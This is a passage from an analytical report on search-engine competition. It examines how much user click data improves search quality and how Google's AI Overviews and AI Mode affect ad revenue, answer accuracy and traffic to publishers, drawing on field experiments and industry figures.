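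Schaefer and Sapi's *Data Network Effects* (2019) examined whether clicks improve a search engine more when it knows more about the people clicking. They used about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010. Among queries that started with a click-through rate of 25% and had 10,000 searches in the month, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points if the users had long search histories and 4.8 points if they had short ones. If that difference is causal, a rival that receives Google's clicks without the users' histories would improve less from them than Google does. But "long" meant an average of 4.8 recorded searches per user and "short" meant 2.8, and people who search a lot may differ in other ways. They published a later version in 2023 as *Complementarities in learning from data*.

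A cleaner test is to take data away from a working search engine. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run in April 2020 on Cliqz, a small German engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm and index the same but produced results using different shares of its click records, from 0.1% to 100%. Assessors then rated the top five results for 493 queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine or how much data had produced them.

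For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, they were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. The experiment cannot show whether Google's data would have closed the gap.

Two features of the design probably make rare queries look more important than they are. First, Klein and colleagues scaled down each click count and rounded the result down, so a page with a single click for some query lost it even when 90% of the data was kept. Removing clicks at random would have spared nine in ten of those pages. Second, they count 74% of traffic as rare, but they judge rarity by one week of searches from Cliqz's small group of users. A query that appeared once there might be common on Google. On Bing, Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of searches were for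 queries made fewer than 100 times in a year. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Klein and colleagues did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller data sets. Retraining would have made its results worse.

They also describe a field experiment in China by Lei, Chen and Sen, in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*. A smaller search engine had been using the market leader's data to suggest searches to its users. When it lost access to that data, clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%. The smaller engine's algorithm could adapt to the loss, unlike Cliqz's, but the result covers only suggestions, which are one part of a search engine.

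### What doubling the data is worth

The estimate most directly relevant to Google and Bing uses Bing's records. Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 queries that did not appear in those records in the year to January 2022, followed them for the next year, and measured how often people clicked on the top result.

Following the same queries was not quite enough, because the people making them change. People who search for a news event early want to read about it, while later searchers may only want to check a date. In Bing's logs, the click-through rate jumped when Bing changed the top result and otherwise drifted down, which is consistent with this kind of shift. The researchers therefore counted only the improvement that came through changes in the top result.

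They found that click-through grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches. This means that the gain depends on the ratio between the old and new amounts of data. Going from 1,000 searches to 2,000 helps about as much as going from a million to two million, although the second step takes a thousand times as many searches. Going up tenfold is worth a little more than three doublings. The table applies their published formula to Bing's rate of 23.5%:

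| Bing's data, compared with what it has | Click-through rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 23.5% | – |
| 2 times | 24.1% | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 24.7% | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 25.6% | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 28.0% | 4.5 |

Allcott and colleagues calculate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate to 24.8%. By their formula, that corresponds to between four and five times Bing's data. The court record puts Google's lead across all devices at fifteen times, and the study's figure is probably lower because it covers desktop computers. Fifteen times the data would raise Bing's rate to about 26.0%. The gain would be nearly double the study's estimate, but still only 2.5 points.

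A smaller engine would gain more from the same access to Google's data. For an engine with a hundredth of Bing's data and an equally good algorithm, the formula gives a rate of about 20.0%, which the access would raise by almost 5 percentage points. This is consistent with the Cliqz experiment and with the court's finding that even a little data can noticeably improve an engine that has hardly any.

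The log studies broadly agree on the size of the gain. Between 300 and 1,900 searches, He and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points, while the formula from Bing gives 1.5. Between 1 and 5,000 searches, Schaefer and Sapi's published estimate is 3 to 5 points, while the formula gives 6.1. The formula is an extrapolation for very popular queries, since few new queries reach that many searches.

### Why sharing data barely moves market shares in the simulation

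Allcott and colleagues put this formula into their model of how people choose between Google and Bing. They simulated a rule requiring Google to share its click-and-query data, so that each engine's results are as good as if it had received every query. Google's market share stayed at 88.9%, and the average user gained one cent a year.

Data sharing would move few searches from Google to Bing, for three reasons that compound. The data improve Bing's results only slightly, people in the field experiment hardly responded to better or worse results, and most Google users would never find out that Bing had improved because they don't use it. Removing the last obstacle alone makes little difference. If everyone paid attention and knew how good both engines were, Google would have 75.7% of searches without data sharing and 75.6% with it.

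The second effect is the least certain, because it rests on the imprecise result from reversing the order of Bing's links. The researchers therefore reran the simulation with the strongest response to quality consistent with their evidence. Sharing data then mattered more, but still much less than giving people experience of Bing. They also assume that Google does not react, and expect that any reaction, such as a change to its page design, would make sharing even less effective.

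Reversing links may be a poor way to measure how rare queries affect an engine's reputation, because the right page stays on the screen, a little further down, while an engine with a thin index may not have the page at all. Apple's John Giannandrea testified that users "would become suspicious if they knew something existed" and the engine couldn't find it. People may remember a few such failures even though they may barely change an average over all searches.

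None of the log studies measures index coverage well. Klein and colleagues held the index fixed, and almost all the clicks in He and colleagues' study went to pages the engine already had. Yet the court found that query data help decide which pages belong in the index. An engine that received Google's data would still have to pay for the crawling.

Click-through is also an imperfect measure of quality. People may not click because the results are bad, or because the page has already answered them. It is also unclear how much a percentage point of click-through matters. He and colleagues imagine a newcomer that reaches 60% without any user data while the established engines are at 70%. A gain of 2 or 3 points would then equal 20% to 30% of the gap. The 60% is hypothetical, but the example shows how a small change in the rate could have a larger effect on competition. They also say that a major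 improvement in the algorithm could outweigh the larger engine's advantage.

The simulation also leaves out the rest of the feedback loop, in which better data would raise a rival's advertising income and let it bid more for defaults. Better data might also persuade investors to back a new search engine. The result is therefore best read as a short-run prediction for Bing.

Bing's record on Windows suggests that data and distribution work together. The US Department of Justice cites the court's finding that the extra searches Bing gets as the default in Edge have brought its quality on Windows desktops nearly level with Google's. Bing seems to have needed a default to get the data, yet most searches on Windows still go to Google. Klein and colleagues similarly consider data sharing necessary for competition but probably not sufficient.

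### Language models and the value of search data

All these estimates predate language models in search. The Bing logs end in January 2023, a month before Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing.

There is good reason to think language models reduce the need for some click data. An internal Google document argued that understanding language requires seeing many examples of people reacting to words, and that search logs supply them. A language model learns much of this from ordinary text. It can recognise a misspelling or connect two phrasings of a question even if nobody has clicked on anything. Small engines used to be at a disadvantage in these tasks.

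It is much less clear that a model can replace evidence about which pages people found useful. Google still uses that evidence. Search Engine Journal, reporting on a declaration by Google's Liz Reid for the appeal, says user data feed a system called Glue, which records each query, what the user saw and what the user did next. Google also trains models on user data. The declaration was part of Google's case against handing the data over, so Google had reason to stress their value. But stressing their value is hard to reconcile with Google's argument that extra data add little.

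Klein and colleagues treat ChatGPT's arrival in Bing as a test of whether algorithms or data matter more, and point out that Google's worldwide share had hardly changed by September 2024. This is weak evidence, because Bing could have improved a great deal without Google's users noticing, as the field experiment suggests.

Language models may also make a fresh index more valuable. A model's training data goes out of date, and it doesn't include this week's opening hours or the reason the flags at the White House are at half-mast today. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified about this problem and estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT relies on long-tail queries. OpenAI stands to benefit from access to Google's data, but the estimate is plausible because people tend to give a chatbot longer and more specific requests than they type into a search box. To answer those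 requests, an AI search system needs recent copies of pages that few people have ever looked for.

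## How Google placed AI answers in its search results

Google could add AI Overviews to results pages that people already used, so it did not need new contracts with browser and phone makers to introduce them.

### From a test to almost half of searches

Google began testing AI Overviews in May 2023 and released them widely in the United States a year later, according to Digiday's *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*. By July 2025 they covered more than 200 countries and territories, and the number of people who saw one each month had risen from 1.5 billion to more than 2 billion in one quarter.

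The share of searches with an Overview has also grown quickly. In mid-2026 the analytics company Similarweb put it at about 43%, up from about 15%, and the marketing software company Semrush put it at about 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Drecksler (2026) dates Similarweb's 15% figure to a year earlier, while SEOPress (2026) dates it to January 2025. Either way, the share probably at least doubled within a year, since estimates in mid-2025 ranged from 13% to 20%.

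AI Overviews became more common and then less common during 2025, and Google can show fewer of them at any time. Semrush found them for 6.5% of the search terms it tracked in January, 24.6% in July and 15.7% in November, according to SQ Magazine.

Google opened AI Mode to all US users in May 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). Search Engine Journal reported that by that autumn it had 75 million daily users and its US queries had doubled in a quarter. According to Drecksler, Similarweb counted 126 million visits in June 2025 and 279 million in May 2026. Similarweb's counts must leave out most of the use, because 75 million people a day would make more than 2 billion visits a month, so they are better evidence of growth than of size. The growth was also uneven, since SEOPress gives a figure of up to 320 million for March 2026, higher than the count for May.

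### Which searches get an answer

Estimates of how often Google shows AI answers range from 14% of queries to more than half over the same few months, mainly because they used different queries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is based on 55,393 queries from Google's lists of trending searches, half of them about sports. Grossman and colleagues consider their sample of 5,000 queries from real users the most representative part of their study.

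| Measured by | Date | Queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrightEdge, a marketing company | February 2025 | Queries it tracks | 31% |
| Semrush | November 2025 | More than 10 million search terms | 15.7% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 from real users | 51.5% |
| BrightEdge | February 2026 | Queries it tracks | 48% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending queries | 13.7% |

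A tracker's figure also depends on whether it counts search terms or searches. Suppose people search for "facebook" 900 times and ask ten different questions ten times each, and only the questions bring up an Overview. Overviews then appear for 91% of the terms but only 10% of the searches.

In the sample of trending queries, Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. Questions made up only 8% of the sample. If they had made up half, the overall rate would have been about 37% instead of 13.7%. Overviews appeared for 84% of queries that began with "how" and 48% of those that began with "who". They also appeared more often for longer queries, from 3.4% of those with two words to 58% of those with six or more.

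The wording of a search matters less than these gaps suggest, because people who type a full question usually want a different kind of information from people who type a name. To test the effect of wording alone, Grossman and colleagues rewrote 1,000 questions as keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". The share with an Overview fell only from 86% to 77%.

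Google says it shows an Overview when the answer would add something to the ordinary results and its systems have high confidence in the quality. It also says it holds back on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it doesn't publish the criteria. Xu and colleagues found Overviews for only 7.5% of trending political queries, which they consider consistent with such caution, but Grossman and colleagues found them for 93.8% of a separate set of political queries. The trending queries were probably mostly names and events in the news, so the low rate may have little to do with politics. Google's model also took a side in a third of its answers to the sensitive queries.

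### An answer nobody has to ask for

Similarweb estimates that Overviews appear on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. AI Mode, which users have to open, received 0.34% of US searches in early 2026 by SparkToro's count. Google promotes both, yet Overviews reach about a hundred times as many searches as AI Mode. Some people may skip AI Mode because the Overview has already answered them, but the size of the gap suggests that most users weren't looking for an AI answer.

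Google offers no permanent way to turn Overviews off, so people who strongly object to them can only switch search engines. DuckDuckGo has a version of its search without AI, and 18-to-24-year-olds make up 33% of its users, compared with 16% of web users overall. This shows that some young people dislike AI answers, but not how many, since the 33% is a share of a small search engine's users.

Google has also kept changing how prominent AI Mode is. In June 2025 it tested an AI Mode button inside the home page's search box, and that December it tested a way to go directly from Overviews to AI Mode on phones. Between those tests, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, posted that AI Mode would become the default, then said two days later that this did not mean it was replacing the main search page.

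The contracts described at the US trial also bring AI Overviews to users. Apple and Google renewed their Safari deal in 2021, before the feature existed, but Google decides what appears on its results page. To offer iPhone users a rival AI answer in the same place, a company would first have to become Safari's default search engine. On computers and Android phones, Google can also put AI Mode in its own browser, Chrome, without paying anyone.

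The Gemini app is different because people have to open it separately. Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that it had reached 1 billion users by October 2026. Google can also bring Gemini to people through hardware. In October 2025 it launched Android XR, an operating system for headsets and glasses, on Samsung's Galaxy XR headset "with Gemini at the core" (Google, 2025). How much the app's 1 billion users reflect preference depends on how many downloaded it and how many found it already installed on a new phone. The US court has extended its ban on exclusive contracts to the app.

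### Why Google answers queries that earn nothing

Google shows no ads for most informational queries, so it gives up little income by answering them itself. Of the 7,583 results pages with an Overview that Xu and colleagues collected, only 2.2% also had a search ad, and none had an ad inside the Overview. They argue that Google keeps its ad income while publishers lose visits. Their figures better support the simpler point that Overviews mostly appear where Google had few ads to lose. However, they don't report how often ads appeared on pages without an Overview, and they used trending queries, which are rarely about shopping.

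Overviews are also much rarer where people may be about to buy something. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found them for 17% of keyword searches taken from Amazon's shopping site and for 95% of questions that asked for a detailed explanation. Protecting ad income would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere attempt to be useful, since someone who types "star lamp projector galaxy" probably wants to see products.

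Google could lose much more by leaving a question unanswered than the question is worth, because a user who goes to a chatbot for explanations may start shopping there too. With the invented incomes from the earlier auction example, a person who makes 1,000 searches a year brings Google $50, all of it from the 200 searches that carry ads. If an AI answer cost a fifth of a cent to produce, answering the other 800 searches would cost $1.60. Google would recover that cost if the answers lowered the person's chance of leaving by just over three percentage points.

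Search revenue has kept growing since Google introduced AI answers. Revenue from "Google Search and other" rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the total for Google's parent company, Alphabet (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Ad clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4% (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026), which together account for the 12%. Alphabet's net income fell, mostly because of losses on its investments in other companies, while its operating income rose 30%.

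But growth had slowed from 17% in the previous quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google said this was partly because it earns less from AI Mode, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026). The day after the announcement, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall since the company went public in 2004.

In July 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, had told investors that AI Overviews earned money at the same rate as traditional search. The two statements are compatible because they concern different products. An Overview leaves room for the usual ads around it, while AI Mode replaces the results page where Google sells those ads.

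Schindler also said that most AI Mode queries are incremental, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Whether these extra queries make up for AI Mode's lower income per search depends on how much lower it is. If an ordinary search earned 5 cents and an AI Mode search 2 cents, Google would gain only if more than 60% of AI Mode searches were new, so a majority of 55% would not be enough.

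Google is trying to narrow the gap with advertising. It extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries in the same week as the results. Schindler said many AI Mode queries come from people in the early stages of deciding what to buy, whom Google could not previously reach with ads.

### Advertising or subscriptions

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models when a company should put ads in AI answers. For each query from a non-subscriber, the company gives an answer with or without an ad, and the user either reads it or goes elsewhere. Answers with ads bring in money now but make the user less likely to stay. Users who accumulate enough good experience from ad-free answers start paying for a subscription.

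The company should show an ad when

P × R > β × (V₁ − V₀)

where P is the chance that the user reads the answer with the ad and R is the ad income if they do. V₁ is the expected future income from the user after an ad-free answer, V₀ is the same after an answer with an ad, and β discounts future income. The cost of producing the answer appears on both sides and cancels out. If P is one half, β is 0.9 and an ad-free answer adds 4 cents to future income, the right-hand side is 3.6 cents. An ad worth 10 cents then passes the test with an expected 5 cents, while one worth 2 cents does not.

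The rule implies that questions about weeds should mostly stay free of ads even when an advertiser would pay something for them. Competition strengthens this conclusion because users who dislike ads can switch to another service. In the researchers' simulations, filling answers with ads raises income at first but shrinks the user base, and removing the ads later doesn't fully reverse the loss.

These results depend on the assumption that users care about ads, which the experiment by Allcott and colleagues did little to support. A default would also weaken the competitive pressure, since people who never reconsider their search engine will not leave over an extra ad. Under the model, Google can therefore show more ads than a chatbot that people have to seek out.

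ChatGPT also shows ads, though Anthropic has kept its products free of them. The share of US ChatGPT conversations with an ad rose from 14% in May 2026 to 26% in June, according to Similarweb figures reported by The Next Web. The ads may earn OpenAI enough to justify them, or the company may be putting short-term income ahead of keeping users.

### How accurate the answers are

Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate", or make things up, "in the ways that other LLM [large language model] experiences might". It reasons that its model writes from pages it has just retrieved, so each claim should have a source.

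Xu and colleagues tested this by splitting 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate factual claims. They had another language model, Grok 4.1, compare each claim with the full text of the pages the Overview cited. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of its verdicts in a sample of 100.

The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim, and for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it. For example, one Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the other 1.4%, the sources conflicted with each other. More than half of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, but only 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims.

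The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The researchers could not collect pages from social media and video sites, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed after Google wrote an answer but before the researchers saved its sources. Health answers did better than average, with about 5% of claims unsupported.

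These figures don't measure how many claims are false, because an unsupported claim can be true and a supported one can repeat a mistake from the page it cites. A claim that no cited page mentions is still a problem for readers, because they can't check it by following the links.

Better sources would not necessarily help, since the researchers found little connection between the quality of an Overview's sources and how faithfully it reported them. They measured quality with a published credibility score for websites that runs from 0 to 1. Sources cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, and links on the rest of the first page averaged 0.61. But the first pages held about 32 links each, half of them to social media and similar sites, and the top three links averaged 0.75, slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. By this measure, which covered only about half of all the links, people who used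 to click on one of the first few results have gained nothing in source quality.

Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites and more likely to use sites that Google owns. On sensitive topics, the AI systems relied on less credible sources.

Google also describes Overviews as backed by "top web results", yet 30% of the websites they cited did not appear on the first page for the same query. Query fan-out may explain much of this. If the model also searches for "remove weeds without chemicals", it can cite a page that ranks first for that query but thirtieth for the user's. Sources from outside the first page scored slightly higher for credibility than the others, so their absence from it is not a sign of poor quality, but it does make it harder for users to see why Google chose them.

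### Preference and placement

Google presents the use of AI answers as evidence that people like them. Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people were happier with search and searching more than ever. Pichai told investors in 2025 that Overviews led to over 10% more queries of the types that show them. In October 2026, he told them that total queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

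Google's count of 2 billion monthly AI Overviews users is almost no evidence of preference, because it includes people who were shown an answer they had not requested. The growth in queries is more informative, but people may search more because the answers are good or because the first answer missed the point and they had to search again. Allcott and colleagues suggested the latter explanation when people who switched to Bing began searching more. A randomised experiment that hid Overviews from some users found no loss of satisfaction.

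Use of AI Mode is better evidence of what people want, since opening it normally takes a deliberate step. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that queries there are about three times as long as traditional ones. This suggests that people go there with questions they would not have typed into an ordinary search box. But a visit reveals less about what the visitor wanted as more buttons and boxes lead to AI Mode. Someone who types a follow-up question under an Overview may not notice that they have switched to AI Mode.

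On October 30, 2026, a Chrome user posted a screenshot of Google's search box without its AI Mode button and called the change "just a test". Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce it, and Google had not commented when Rijo wrote about it five days later. Removing the button would be a good test of demand for AI Mode, because only people who wanted to use it would look for another way in.

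## What AI answers do to clicks on websites

An AI Overview could reduce visits to websites or increase them. Someone who asks how to fix a weedy lawn may read the answer and stop there, or follow one of its links to a gardening site that the ordinary results would have placed too low to notice. Older services that gathered content from other sites mostly sent those sites more readers. When Google News closed in Spain, for example, visits to Spanish publishers fell, according to research cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). But Google News mainly passed readers on to the articles, whereas an Overview can answer their question without a visit. Two research teams have tested the effect by changing what randomly chosen people see on Google.

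### Hiding AI Overviews from some users

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a field experiment on US residents. The researchers recruited participants in January 2026 through Prolific, the survey site that Allcott and colleagues had also used. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The researchers also checked each person's browsing history for the previous 20 days and kept only people who had visited Google at least 10 times, opened at least 25 different websites and been active on at least 10 days, which excluded those who used the computer mainly for surveys.

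Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 took part in the study, according to PPC Land. The researchers left out 19 others whose job was to rate Google's search results, because they would not search like ordinary consumers.

Everyone installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

| Group | People | What they saw |
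|---|---|---|
| Control | 396 | Google's usual results, with AI Overviews |
| Hidden Overviews | 374 | The same results without AI Overviews |
| AI Mode | 295 | AI Mode for every search |

When the extension removed an Overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in the control and hidden groups later said they had noticed no change or were not sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

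The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search with and without one. In the revised results, which Agarwal presented in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), an Overview reduced organic clicks by 39.8%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search. It raised the share of zero-click searches, in which the user clicks on no result, by 34.5%, from 54% to 73%.

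The figures in the April 2026 draft were 38% and 33%, and its averages were 0.61 and 0.38 clicks. The draft covered 70,132 searches, while the June revision covers 68,089. Each average changed by 0.01 clicks between the two versions, which is well within the margin of error.

The 39.8% fall already takes into account the visits that Overviews generate, because the researchers counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews received only about 8% of clicks. On searches where Google had no Overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

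Overviews did not measurably change clicks on ads, which averaged 0.02 per search in both groups. With so few ad clicks, the experiment in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) could have missed a small effect, especially since it had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 planned. Satisfaction did not change either. Both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for information quality, ease of finding things and overall experience.

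Most Overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and nearly all the lost clicks came from those searches. When the Overview appeared lower down, people clicked on other results as often as they did without it. Moving every Overview down the page might not restore the clicks, though, because Google may choose the lower position for searches where people would click anyway.

### AI Mode and a second experiment

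Agarwal and Sen treat their AI Mode results as exploratory because many more people dropped out of that group. Some removed the extension, and others installed software that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who remained clicked on outside websites an average of 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, and rated satisfaction and quality more than a point lower. People who disliked AI Mode were probably the most likely to leave, so the average user might have rated it lower still.

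Wang, Gleason and colleagues published a second experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, in August 2026. They registered their plan in advance and changed what 1,100 people saw on Google during their everyday browsing. Some people had neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode, while others had only AI Mode. Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, according to Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026). Restricting people to AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points.

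The two experiments found closely matching effects from removing Overviews. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, 50% of all searches led to an outside website when Overviews were hidden, compared with 40% when they were not. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, puts the effect at about 40% in both experiments for searches where an Overview appears.

The estimates for AI Mode differ more, since Agarwal and Sen found a fall of 10 points rather than 18.8. Part of the gap may be because they counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so a single click after several questions meant that the search had led to a website. Dropout could also have left them with participants who were better at finding links in AI Mode.

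The participants Wang and colleagues restricted to AI Mode had fewer search sessions but spent longer on each. They trusted the results less, felt less in control, and complained about having fewer sources and trouble reaching particular websites. Clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia all fell.

Use of Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo also rose by 11.2 percentage points. This is a much stronger reaction than Allcott and colleagues found when they reversed the order of Bing's links. It suggests that people will leave a search engine when a change gets in their way enough. But the experiment forced AI Mode on them, whereas Google still lets people choose ordinary results.

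### From affected searches to all searches

The fall of about 40% applies only when an Overview appears, which it did for 41% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The effect on all searches also depends on how often people click when there is no Overview. The April draft puts that at 0.63 clicks per search in the control group. For 100 searches, the calculation is:

| | Searches | Clicks with Overviews | Clicks without Overviews |
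|---|---|---|---|
| Google has an Overview to show | 41 | 41 × 0.37 = 15.2 | 41 × 0.62 = 25.4 |
| Google has none | 59 | 59 × 0.63 = 37.2 | 59 × 0.63 = 37.2 |
| All searches | 100 | 52.4 | 62.6 |

Websites therefore lose about 10 clicks per 100 searches, or 16% of what they would have received from Google.

Counting clicks per person gives a slightly smaller loss. Over two weeks, the average person in the control group clicked through to outside websites 51 times. People whose Overviews were hidden clicked 7.6 more times on the affected searches, which implies that Overviews reduce clicks by about 13%. This method accounts for any extra searching that Overviews cause.

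If Overviews appeared for 60% of searches and had the same effect on each, the loss would rise from 16% to 24%. But the effect might shrink as Google extends them to other kinds of search. Informational searches made up 71% of the sample and lost an average of 0.26 clicks each when an Overview appeared. The researchers found no clear effect for searches meant to reach a particular website or complete a task such as a purchase, although they had far fewer of these to study.

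The experiment covered only computers and ended before Google began opening some Overviews at full length in August 2026. Phones show fewer results below an Overview, so the loss of clicks could be larger on them, but phone users may also click less even without an Overview.

### Browsing records, Wikipedia and Reddit

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, studied the browsing of 900 US adults in 2025. According to 9to5Google, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to results pages without an Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one, and on a link in the Overview itself in only 1%. When an Overview appeared, they were also less likely to search again on Google and, as Fortune (2025) reported, more likely to end their browsing session.

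Pew compared different searches, so the gap in clicks could reflect what people searched for. Someone who wants to know how tall a mountain is may click less than someone looking for a hotel, whether or not an Overview appears. When the extension in Agarwal and Sen's experiment hid Overviews, people clicked 0.62 times per affected search, almost exactly as often as control users did on searches without an Overview. So, at least in that sample, the two kinds of search would have brought similar numbers of clicks without Overviews. Pew's relative difference of 47% is probably not far from the true effect.

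The absolute click rates differ widely, at 15% of visits in Pew's study and around half of searches in the experiment. Different definitions of a click may explain part of the gap. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) counts a click only if the next page a person opened matched a link on the first page of results. It counts other visits to outside sites separately. For Overviews, it checks only the first three links, so it may miss some clicks on their sources.

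Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured visits to Wikipedia. Overviews became a standard part of Google in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach the EU until early 2025. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers therefore compared visits from search engines to the same articles in different languages, from December 2023 to December 2024. They matched 499,927 articles in English and German, and 530,873 in English and French.

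In the German comparison, average monthly search visits per English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or to 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits per German article fell from 624 to 557, or to 89.2% of the earlier level. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 94.5%, so English articles lost 5.45% relative to German ones. They lost 4.82% relative to French ones. Visits fell in all three languages, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have put the English loss at almost 16%, about three times the estimated effect of Overviews.

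Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia received 100 million fewer visits a month as a result. If the whole loss came from the 40% of readers who are in the United States, their visits from search fell by about 13%. That is close to the 16% from the experiment, even though Overviews were much rarer in 2024. Perhaps Overviews appeared unusually often for the questions that lead people to Wikipedia. Readers outside the United States also began to see them during the year, and something else may have reduced traffic to English Wikipedia.

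The estimate depends on the assumption that English and German visits would have followed the same trend without Overviews. When the researchers tested a false launch date of March 2024, they found no significant drop. Unrelated shifts after the real launch could explain the German result only if they were more than 40% as large as the largest shift before it. A comparison with Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gives a loss of 16.5%. All the comparisons show a loss, but its size varies.

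Reddit, a site of user-run discussion groups, appears to have gained. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares 70,683 ordinary groups with 34,329 adult groups, which Google leaves out of Overviews. After Overviews launched, average daily comments rose by 9% in the ordinary groups and fell by 11% in the adult ones. The number of people commenting each day rose by 12% in the ordinary groups and fell by 2% in the adult ones.

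Comments don't measure visits directly, and adult groups may have declined for other reasons. Still, Reddit could have gained from Overviews while Wikipedia lost. Wikipedia often ranks near the top of the ordinary results, so an Overview pushes down a link that many people would have clicked. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit seldom ranks that high but is among the sources that Overviews cite most, following its data-sharing agreement with Google. Overviews could therefore give Reddit more exposure while taking fewer clicks from it. Reddit's shareholders have nonetheless sued the company over traffic that they believe it lost to Overviews.

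### Figures from marketers and publishers

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. The figure comes from SparkToro, which sells audience research software to marketers and analysed browsing data from Similarweb. It includes searches that would have ended without a click even if Google had shown no AI answer. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 60% of control users' searches ended without a click, compared with 50% when Overviews were hidden. Many people only want a fact that Google already displays, or they search again with different words.

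Companies that sell search marketing tools and advice have reported larger losses, but they have a commercial interest in the subject because website owners who fear losing visitors may buy their services. Ahrefs' press release *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026) is about top-ranking pages and gives an earlier figure of 34.5%. The 58% is closer to the experimental result than it seems, because clicks on the first ordinary result in Agarwal and Sen's experiment fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, when an Overview appeared at the top of the page. Ahrefs' figure describes the pages that lose the most clicks, so it does not represent all websites.

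Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that its clients' organic click-through rate for queries with Overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, and their rate for paid ads fell by 68%, PPC Land reports. The analysis covered 42 clients. The experiment found no effect on ad clicks, so the fall for ads is a reason to doubt that Overviews caused the whole decline. The set of queries that bring up an Overview also changed over those fifteen months.

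Publishers asking regulators to restrict Google have given them figures on lost clicks. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK Competition and Markets Authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, collected evidence from members including Condé Nast and Hearst. Digiday reports that many of these members' brands saw click-through rates fall by 10% to 25% in a year, even where their search rankings were stable. This range is more consistent than DMG Media's figure with the experiment's 13% to 16% across all searches, although the association chose which evidence to submit.

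However, industry data from Semrush showed that the zero-click rate for search terms with Overviews fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to the advertising trade publication AdExchanger. People may have learned to use the links, but the share of Semrush's search terms with an Overview also changed greatly during 2025. If Google added Overviews to searches where people click more, the average zero-click rate would fall even if nobody changed their behaviour.

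### Google's objections

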